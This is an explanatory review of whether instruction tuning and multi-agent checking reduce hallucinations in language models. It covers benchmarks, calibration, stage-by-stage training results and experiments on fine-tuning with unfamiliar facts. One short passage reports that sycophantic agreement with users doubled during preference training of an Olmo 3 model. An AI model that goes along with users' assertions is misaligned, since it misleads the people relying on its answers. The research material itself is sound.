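# Multi-agent checking and instruction tuning as ways to make language models more factually reliable

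## What factual reliability means and what each method changes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use chat assistants built on these models to look up facts, summarise documents and draft reports. The models also produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of one of the researchers behind the paper.

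Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions and good responses, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In multi-agent checking, several running copies of a model, called agents, read and revise one another's answers. This normally changes only the procedure for answering a question and leaves the weights unchanged.

### From base model to assistant

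Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The model learns most of its parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce without looking anything up, during this training. But a base model is hard to question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this by giving an instruction to two versions of a small Ministral model. The base version continues the instruction as if it were a passage to complete, while the tuned version answers it.

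Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, continues the training on pairs, each with an instruction *x* and a good response *y*. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, takes this form in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026):

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *T* for the number of tokens in the response, and *P* for the probability that the model assigns to the response's token at position *t*, given the instruction and the response so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the example response more probable. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) notes that the conventional loss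 counts the response's tokens but not the instruction's.

The formula has no term for whether a response is true. If an example response names Edison as the inventor of the telephone, training on it makes "Edison" more probable. Any gain in factuality therefore has to come from the choice of example responses or from the side effects of learning to answer at all. Factual recall can be a small part of the examples. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 3.1 base models on about 939,000 prompts. Roughly half concern mathematics or code, and about 11% are classed as knowledge recall.

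Preference training usually follows. People or a scoring model compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Lambert and colleagues then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward only when a check confirms the result, as with a mathematics problem.

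The influential superficial alignment hypothesis holds that these later stages add little to what a model knows and mostly teach format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal states. For statements with a negation, the classifiers recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. When the task was to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the relevant information was present in the internal states. So training can improve or worsen answers without adding a fact. However, both tasks supplied the material in the prompt, and the results may differ when a model has to recall a fact from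 memory.

Multi-agent checking takes place after training. In multi-agent debate, the best-known version, agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise over one or more rounds. Each round changes the text that the agents read. Agents with the same weights have the same parametric knowledge, so an exchange can bring out a fact that one answer missed, but it cannot supply a fact that none of them holds unless they can look things up.

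Checking works well when separate answers disagree, as with the chatbot that gave three birthdays, because the disagreement exposes the error. But many errors recur when the model is asked again. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) resampled answers to questions that post-trained models had answered wrongly with very high confidence. In 68.4% of cases, the new samples kept giving the same false name.

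Multi-agent checking also uses more computation. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice write nine answers, while a single model writes one. A fair test therefore compares checking with a method that uses the same amount of computation but involves no exchange between agents. The usual choice is majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers.

### What the measures count

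Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a text or instruction that the model received. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) counts failures of both kinds as hallucinations. Crediting Edison with the telephone is a failure of factuality. The survey's example of unfaithfulness is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the retrieved passage puts it in the Great Lakes region. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful but false. OpenAI uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for plausible but false statements, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

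A grader needs only three labels for answers to short questions: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark that uses these labels and whose questions each have a single indisputable answer. A response counts as "not attempted" when the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. The paper's ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those on which it lacks confidence.

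Longer answers mix true and false, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim against a reference source, in their case Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with the set of atomic claims *A*, the score is the supported share:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by the source}]$$

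The indicator 𝟙 equals one for a supported claim and zero otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over only the prompts it answers. On biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each refusal counts as zero, the scores become 50.0% and 42.3%, which cuts the gap by about half. That recount is too harsh on ChatGPT, since declining is often better than inventing a biography, but it shows how much of a FActScore lead can depend on which prompts a model declines.

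FActScore also ignores how much an answer covers, so a biography with only three claims can score 100% if all three are supported. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual supplement, a recall term that divides the number of supported claims by a target *K* and is capped at one. With a target of 20, the three-claim biography has perfect precision but a recall of 0.15.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The common summary is expected calibration error, which Huang, Li and colleagues compute by sorting *N* answers into ten bins by confidence:

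$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each bin *B*, the formula takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and weights it by the bin's size. A bin with 90% average confidence and 60% right answers has a gap of 0.3. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much, since one that answers a fifth of all questions correctly and assigns 20% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero.

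### One hundred questions, two models

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right out of all questions) | 60% | 55% | A |
| Error rate (wrong out of all questions) | 40% | 15% | B |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 78.6% | B |

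If model B guessed on the 30 questions it abstained from and got five right, it would end with 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as model A. The two models could have identical knowledge and differ only in how readily they answer. A training method that turned B into A would gain five points on an accuracy leaderboard and add 25 false statements.

OpenAI reports similar results for two real models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors.

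Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by answering only easy questions. A model that attempts one question and gets it right scores 100%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark, acknowledges the incentives to guess and to hedge, and also reports the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy as a compromise. That mean is 60% for model A and 64.7% for model B. Subtracting points for wrong answers would be another compromise. No formula can settle how bad an error is compared with a blank, because that depends on how the model is used.

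### Why "instruct" models are a poor test of instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with the "instruct" version that its developer released usually shows the combined effect of instruction tuning and other training. The released version has usually gone through preference training too, and often reinforcement learning after that.

A few developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every training stage, so others can see which stage changed a score. Tülu 3 is one such line of models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at a single model size.

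On TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 after instruction tuning, 56.1 after preference training and 55.0 at the end. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 55.7 to 67.9 to 67.6. Anyone who looked only at the final model could easily have credited instruction tuning with the nine to twelve points gained during preference training. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, did not improve. The smaller model stayed at about 29 throughout, and the larger one fell from 48.6 to 46.5. These comparisons start after instruction tuning, so they isolate the effect of preference training but don't show how instruction tuning changed the base model.

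In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues asked the smaller Tülu 3 model 22,267 factual questions at each stage of training, starting with the base model. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counted the answers with confidence of 95% or above. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
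|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards (RLVR) | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

A well-calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of such answers. The base model meets that standard and the instruction-tuned checkpoint does not, so tuning accounts for some of the miscalibration here, and later stages add more. Confident errors increased nearly fourteenfold from the first stage to the last, but confident correct answers also multiplied, so the last column shows a less severe change. The measure is also sensitive to wording. In a second line of models, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, apparently because the tuned model answered in full sentences and the filler words lowered the average probability.

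Researchers also typically prompt the two kinds of model differently, showing a base model a few worked examples and giving an instruct model its chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from LLaMA-3-8B's instruct version, its confident errors dropped from 637 to 108, against 18 for the base model. The format therefore accounts for about 85% of the instruct model's excess confident errors, compared with about two thirds in Qwen3-8B and about half in Mistral-7B. These counts do not really support the researchers' conclusion that changed weights account for most of the overconfidence.

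The base model is also not always a clean starting point, because developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) points out.

The training stages also matter for multi-agent checking. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, going along with what a user asserts) more than doubled at the DPO stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). An agent that does this may be poor at criticizing other agents' answers.

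### What the "Hallucination to Truth" review covers

In their review *Hallucination to Truth*, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in January 2026, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) judge both methods favourably. They screened 14,685 records and selected 64 papers. They conclude that training on factual, domain-specific data "substantially enhances" reliability, and in a heading in their synthesis of results, they describe hybrid and multi-agent systems as more effective.

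Rahman and colleagues included papers that use language models to verify external claims and excluded work that dealt only with hallucination or internal consistency, so most of their evidence on tuning concerns models trained to check claims. BioBERT, a small model for biomedical text, reached 80.2% accuracy at judging clinical claims, against 53.6% for a fine-tuned Llama3-70B and 34.3% for the same Llama model without tuning. MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, came within a point of GPT-4 at deciding whether documents support a claim.

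These are strong results for checking. A checker receives a finished claim, often with the evidence beside it, and picks one of a few labels. A model that answers a question must decide whether to answer and produce the claim itself, usually from memory. Skill at the first task may help with the second, but BioBERT's 80.2% doesn't measure how often a tuned assistant's answers are true. The review includes work closer to that question, such as a method by Tran and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on its own verified responses. But the gain it reports from that project, from 60.6% to 73.6% on medical questions, comes from retrieval guided by fact-checks.

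The multi-agent evidence is skewed in the same way. LoCal assigns agents to split a claim into parts, reason about the parts and evaluate the result, and it beat strong single-model baselines by up to 7.75%. PACAR, which plans its steps and can use search, scored 72.6% against 55.7% for ChatGPT on claims that need four linked pieces of evidence. These agents have specialised roles and, in PACAR's case, outside tools, so they differ considerably from several copies of one model reading each other's answers. The quoted scores also leave out how much computation each system used. Rahman and colleagues warn that multi-agent collaboration remains vulnerable to cascading errors, in which one faulty step causes errors in the next.

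The review therefore leaves largely untested the more common situation, where a person asks a question and a model writes the answer. Does instruction tuning alone, without the preference training that usually follows it, reduce false statements in these answers? Does an exchange between agents reduce them more than voting with the same amount of computation? When scores rise, has the model become more accurate, or has only its willingness to answer changed?

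## The case that instruction tuning makes models more factual

A base model trained on many statements that Canberra is the capital of Australia may still respond with another quiz question when asked for the capital. The argument for instruction tuning is that training on thousands of requests paired with answers teaches a model to answer with facts it already stores.

Supporters also say that tuning keeps a model closer to text in its prompt, such as an article to summarise, and helps it learn more from new documents. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others, because a model can summarise an article accurately and still be no better at recalling facts.

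### Stored facts that a model fails to retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four separate questions about it, two of which ran in reverse, from the usual answer back to the subject. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages but recalled only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

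So there is plenty for a better retrieval method to recover. But these frontier models had already gone through post-training, so even a full training recipe can leave that much unrecovered.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ran a cleaner test, mostly on a small 410-million-parameter model. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of the model on 1,000 facts about them. One copy saw the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other saw them in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a command. In a second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

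Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts tested. Neither had seen the form "- Capital of X:", and when given it, the statement-only copy got 0% right while the other got 97.7%. Quadrupling the second stage left the statement-only copy at 0%. Earlier practice with requests therefore determined whether the model could retrieve facts it learned later when they were requested in a new form.

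Practice helped even when its answers were false. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, the model still averaged 68% on two unfamiliar request forms, compared with 1% after statements alone. Practice on currencies gave 94%. They traced much of the effect to the model's internal state just before the answer. Copying that state from a successful request into a failing one raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%.

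This is strong evidence that learning to answer is separate from learning facts. But the skill can be narrow. On "X's capital is", the practised copy reached only 16.5%, and on one other rewording it did worse than the statement-only copy. Rewriting the failing request to end in "is" brought the statement-only copy to 94.8% with no further training. A good prompt did nearly as much as tuning, so any comparison between a base model and a tuned one depends heavily on how researchers prompt the base model.

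### What ordinary instruction data does to recall

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the original LLaMA-7B with ten versions, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. Such datasets word similar tasks in many ways, so the researchers expected tuning to make a model less sensitive to wording. One test measured how often a model's top prediction stayed the same across paraphrases such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y".

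The base model gave consistent answers 81.9% of the time, and the ten tuned versions did so between 80.5% and 84.8% of the time. Six of them beat the base model by more than 1.4 points, the amount its own score varied between prompts. Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 72.0% for the tuned versions against 71.8% for the base model. Every tuned version scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with between 33.6% and 45.3% against the base model's 31.1%. But random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the base model's low score may have been due to the format as much as the content.

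To explain the gain in consistency, Fierro and colleagues used an earlier three-step account of how models recall facts. The model first gathers attributes associated with the subject, then carries the relation (such as birthplace) to the end of the prompt, and finally extracts the answer there. To measure the first step, they took the 50 words or word pieces most strongly present in the model's internal state at the subject's name, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. The share that appeared was higher for all ten tuned versions than for the base model. They found no sign that tuning improved how the model handles the relation, and versions with weaker extraction were less consistent. On this account, tuning helps when it enriches what the model gathers about the subject without damaging extraction.

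The account is plausible but rests on correlations, and some versions of the model gathered more associated words without becoming more consistent. An associated word also isn't necessarily the answer. For example, Warsaw and Paris are both associated with Marie Curie, but only Warsaw is her birthplace.

The most direct evidence against the claim that tuning improves retrieval comes from *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026), which describes an entry in a contest to recall facts without looking them up. Khalil and Mourad gave base models a few completed examples and an unfinished line, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". On 100 questions about area, with a 5% margin of error, the base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88% right. The tuned version got 59% with its chat format and 58% with the base model's style of prompt. The base version led by 35 points for Gemma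 3 12B, but by only 8 for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo. These scores are slightly inflated because Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions. However, the base version of Gemma 3 27B also won on all six kinds of fact in the contest itself.

They sampled each model repeatedly. The base version gave the right area at least once for 95% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for 69%. They conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. That conclusion is too strong, given how completely Jang and colleagues could hide a stored fact by changing the end of a request. The tuned versions are also the developers' finished releases, so the loss may come from a later stage than instruction tuning.

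*ListQA* (2026) reports the opposite result. On questions that call for a list of facts, tuned models beat their base versions in all three pairs tested, even though only the base models received worked examples. Part of the gain came from more relevant and better structured responses, which are useful to a reader but don't mean the model recalled more facts. Tuning clearly makes stored facts easier to get with a plain question, but the advantage can disappear or reverse when the base model is carefully prompted.

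### Learning from new documents

The experiment with invented capitals suggests that a model should practise answering questions before it reads new material. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had tried this with real documents in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They trained Llama 2 models on Wikipedia articles about 2023, whose content was mostly new to the models, and tested them on questions about 256 films. They also had other articles, with matching questions, for practice.

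| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None on the new articles | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions with their own articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

After training on the articles alone, the smaller model could predict their text almost perfectly but answered only slightly more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Training it on practice questions afterwards, which is the usual order, raised its score by less than three percentage points. The best method trained the model first on practice questions, then on those questions together with their articles, and finally on the new articles. This raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%.

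Most of the gain depended on training with questions alongside the articles that answer them. Training on questions alone first added eight points for the large model but only one for the small one. The small model later scored 38.2% when each practice question appeared three times before its article, compared with 27.2% when the article came first. It also benefited when the practice and test subjects differed, scoring 36.9% after practice on topics other than film, compared with 23.6% for the usual order.

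These results are good evidence for changing how developers update a model. They are weaker evidence about assistants trained in the usual way, where most of the training on documents comes before instruction tuning, although developers who mix instruction data into pretraining may already get some of the benefit. The small model was also much more accurate with the relevant article in its prompt than when it answered from memory, getting 72.2% of the questions right without any extra training.

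### What InstructGPT improved, and at which stage

Much of the belief that tuning makes models truthful goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at OpenAI, first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings and used it to tune the model further with reinforcement learning. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes up to 175 billion parameters.

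InstructGPT was more faithful to supplied text than GPT-3. On customers' tasks that should draw only on that text, such as summarising, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both results compare untuned GPT-3 with a model that had been through every stage of tuning, so they don't separate the effects of the stages.

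The paper's appendix separates the stages on TruthfulQA, using automatic graders. These are the scores of the largest models when prompted with a few sample questions and answers:

| Stage | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

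Instruction tuning nearly doubled the largest model's share of truthful answers, but almost half of those answers were uninformative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only two points, and reinforcement learning produced nearly all the remaining gain. The two smaller models each gained about seven points on this measure from instruction tuning. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the largest instruction-tuned model was truthful 85.2% of the time, largely because it declined to answer. It was both truthful and informative only 20.6% of the time, slightly less than GPT-3.

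Even the finished InstructGPT model answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few such questions.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), a later paper, complicates the TruthfulQA result further. It used a multiple-choice version of the test, on which accuracy fell by an average of 25% during instruction tuning and preference training, and instruction tuning accounted for most of the fall. Tuning can evidently make a model better at writing truthful answers but worse at choosing the true option from a list.

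### Base and tuned models side by side

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema et al., 2024) scored models on 15 tasks and averaged the results into one score for faithfulness and one for factuality. The table shows the change in points from each base model to a tuned version of it.

| Base model | Tuned version | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
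| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Faithfulness rose in five of the seven comparisons. Factuality fell in three, and only Vicuna's rose by more than 2.4 points. Some of these versions, including Zephyr, also had preference training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

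The pattern makes some sense, because sticking to a supplied text is a skill a model can learn on one article and use on the next, whereas learning where one film premiered doesn't help it recall where another did. Practice in answering can also transfer, as the invented capitals showed, but the leaderboard's prompts included worked examples for some tasks. Those examples show a base model what kind of answer to produce, so tuning has less to add.

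However, the faithfulness score overstates the benefit of tuning, because it combines summarising and reading comprehension with tests of whether a model follows detailed instructions, which is exactly what instruction tuning trains. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, reran the leaderboard's tasks on more models and reported the score's components separately. Among 13 pairs with the standard transformer design, overall faithfulness rose in 12. Instruction following rose in all 13, by between 7 and 34 points, but reading comprehension fell in nine. Some of those falls may be artefacts, because parts of the reading test require an exact match and penalise a correct answer in a full sentence. Even so, much of the apparent gain in faithfulness comes from better instruction following, and the evidence that tuned models read supplied text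 more accurately is weaker than the overall score suggests.

In the same pairs, the change in factuality ranged from −6 to +4 points. Tuning raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but didn't raise any model's score on TriviaQA, which tests plain recall. Higher TruthfulQA scores can therefore be mistaken for a general gain in knowledge.

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* also tests instruction tuning on its own. The researchers reset a quarter of the attention layers (the parts that move information between positions in a text) in Llama 3 8B, retrained those layers and then applied only instruction tuning. Faithfulness rose by 4.3 points and factuality by 0.8, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 0.1. Resetting layers had weakened the model, so the exact figures may not hold for an intact one, but they are consistent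 with the near-constant accuracy of the ten tuned LLaMA versions.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) scored the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on long answers. The models described 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark and wrote 500 biographies. Automatic checkers compared the atomic claims in these answers with web pages or Wikipedia.

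| Stage | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: FActScore | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 7 | 77.9% | 75.6 | 9 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 25 | 76.6% | 76.5 | 200 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| Verifiable rewards (RLVR) | 29 | 78.5% | 78.4 | 229 | 51.8% | 72.4 |

The biography FActScore more than doubles after instruction tuning, but Becker and colleagues count every refusal as fully supported, whereas Min and colleagues' original measure excludes refusals. Without refusals, the three biography scores work out to about 33, 44 and 49, which removes more than half of the increase. The people the later checkpoints wrote about were also probably the better-known ones.

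The claim counts still show a real improvement in the biographies. From the first checkpoint to the last, unsupported claims fell by more than half, from roughly 10,500 to 4,500, while supported claims rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860. On WildHalu, the number of unsupported claims was about 2,000 at both checkpoints.

All of this improvement came after instruction tuning. Becker and colleagues did not score the base model, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning made the model more or less factual. After that stage, 69% of the checked claims in the model's biographies were unsupported. The researchers attribute this partly to example responses that contain facts the base model never properly learned.

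## The case that instruction tuning teaches models to guess

Becker and colleagues' partial explanation for Olmo 3's unsupported claims rests on an older argument that tuning can make a model less truthful even if every example response is true. According to this argument, the harm comes from the gap between what a response states and what the model already knows.

### How a true answer can teach guessing

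John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk, summarised by the news site The Decoder, that instruction tuning teaches models to guess. Suppose the tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model already stores this fact, so it only has to learn to answer when asked. Now suppose the data also include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, but the base model has never come across *Solo*. The answer in the data is accurate, but the model gives it a low probability. The loss is therefore high, and each training step makes the answer more probable anyway.

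The model can lower that loss by memorising the title, which helps with one question. It can also become more likely to produce a plausible title whenever a question asks for one, which helps a little with every unfamiliar film in the data. Learning to say "I don't know" helps with none of them if no example response contains it. Schulman worries that the model learns to answer when it doesn't know the answer, and then does the same with users' questions.

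Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already put the point more generally. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and instruction tuning is one form of it. A demonstrator who knows more than the model acts on information *h* that the model lacks. The model's best imitation then has this form, where *x* is the response:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

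In effect, the model guesses *h* according to how likely it finds each possibility, then responds as if it had known *h*. For example, a model might assign a 40% chance that a composer was born in Vienna, 35% Prague and 25% Budapest. An expert who knows the birthplace names it without hedging, so a model that imitates the expert perfectly would name Vienna 40% of the time and never sound unsure.

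If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the mismatch may instead teach the model to hold back. The people who write example responses usually can't tell what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a large model writes the responses for a small one, as with Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 instructions and machine-written responses.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how far the habit of guessing spreads beyond the new facts. A model might memorise those facts and otherwise change very little. To test this, researchers need to know which facts the model had before tuning.

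### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | How the base model answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Its top answer is right with every prompt |
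| Maybe known | Its top answer is right with some prompts |
| Weakly known | Its top answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes gives the right one |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer |

They then tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes on other facts it had already known, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Most of the harm came late in training, so stopping early avoided much of it. Changing the answers for unknown facts to "I don't know" also helped, though the model then answered fewer questions.

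The harm also extended to other kinds of questions. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues read this as support for Schulman's account. The two kinds of questions share no facts, so the model appeared to have picked up a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it had learned before.

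### 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones

Two years later, Gekhman helped challenge that reading in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the experiment with open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The questions covered four kinds of fact: a place's country, a country's capital, and an artistic work's language and country of origin. The training set had 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. The researchers tested the model on other highly known facts of the same kinds, which they had held out of tuning.

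In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned how to answer in the required form, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to memorise the unknown facts. By the end it got 95% of those right, but its accuracy on the held-out facts had fallen to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from tuning itself.

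The study counts a wrong answer as a "hallucination" only if the model answered the same question correctly before tuning. This makes the measurement clean, because every such error is a loss. But it excludes wrong answers about facts the model never knew, which are the main concern of Schulman's argument. A model could retain every fact it knew and still become much more likely to make up others, and this test would not detect the change.

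The 15-point figure also applies only to the facts the model knew best, which made up 47% of the questions that Kaplan and colleagues classified. Maybe-known facts made up 32%, and accuracy on those fell from about 64% to 43%. That drop matters for ordinary use because people often ask about things a model recalls only some of the time.

Training on highly known facts alone also had a drawback, because it made the model worse at recalling weakly known ones. The base model got about 16% of the weakly known facts right, but only 4–5% after this training. After tuning on the mixture of known and unknown facts, it got about 14% right. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only on easy facts makes the difficult ones harder to recall. A developer who removes every unfamiliar fact from the training data could therefore make the model lose some of the facts it barely knows.

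### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning about one place would damage what a model knows about another. Schulman's behavioural account is that tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, so unknown facts should do similar harm whatever names they contain. A capacity account is that new facts compete with old ones for limited storage, so the losses should be widespread and depend mainly on how many facts the model has to learn. An interference account is that training on a new name disturbs what the model stores about similar names, so the harm should depend on how similar the names are.

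To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training were the same in both conditions, and the model learned every invented fact in each.

Training on a million places with name-like names cut accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points, while using identifiers instead cut it by no more than four points at any scale. This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, since the model stored a million new facts about the identifiers with hardly any loss. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones made almost no difference, so the drop depended on the place's name rather than the answer.

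Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of an identifier. Before any tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

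| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

A simplified model of memory shows how this could happen. It represents each subject, such as a city, by a vector *k* and each possible answer by a vector *u*. Learning that a new subject has the answer *a* changes the score of every answer *y* for an old subject *h*:

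$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such updates, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy". If the two vectors are at right angles, the last factor is zero and the update doesn't change the scores for Milan.

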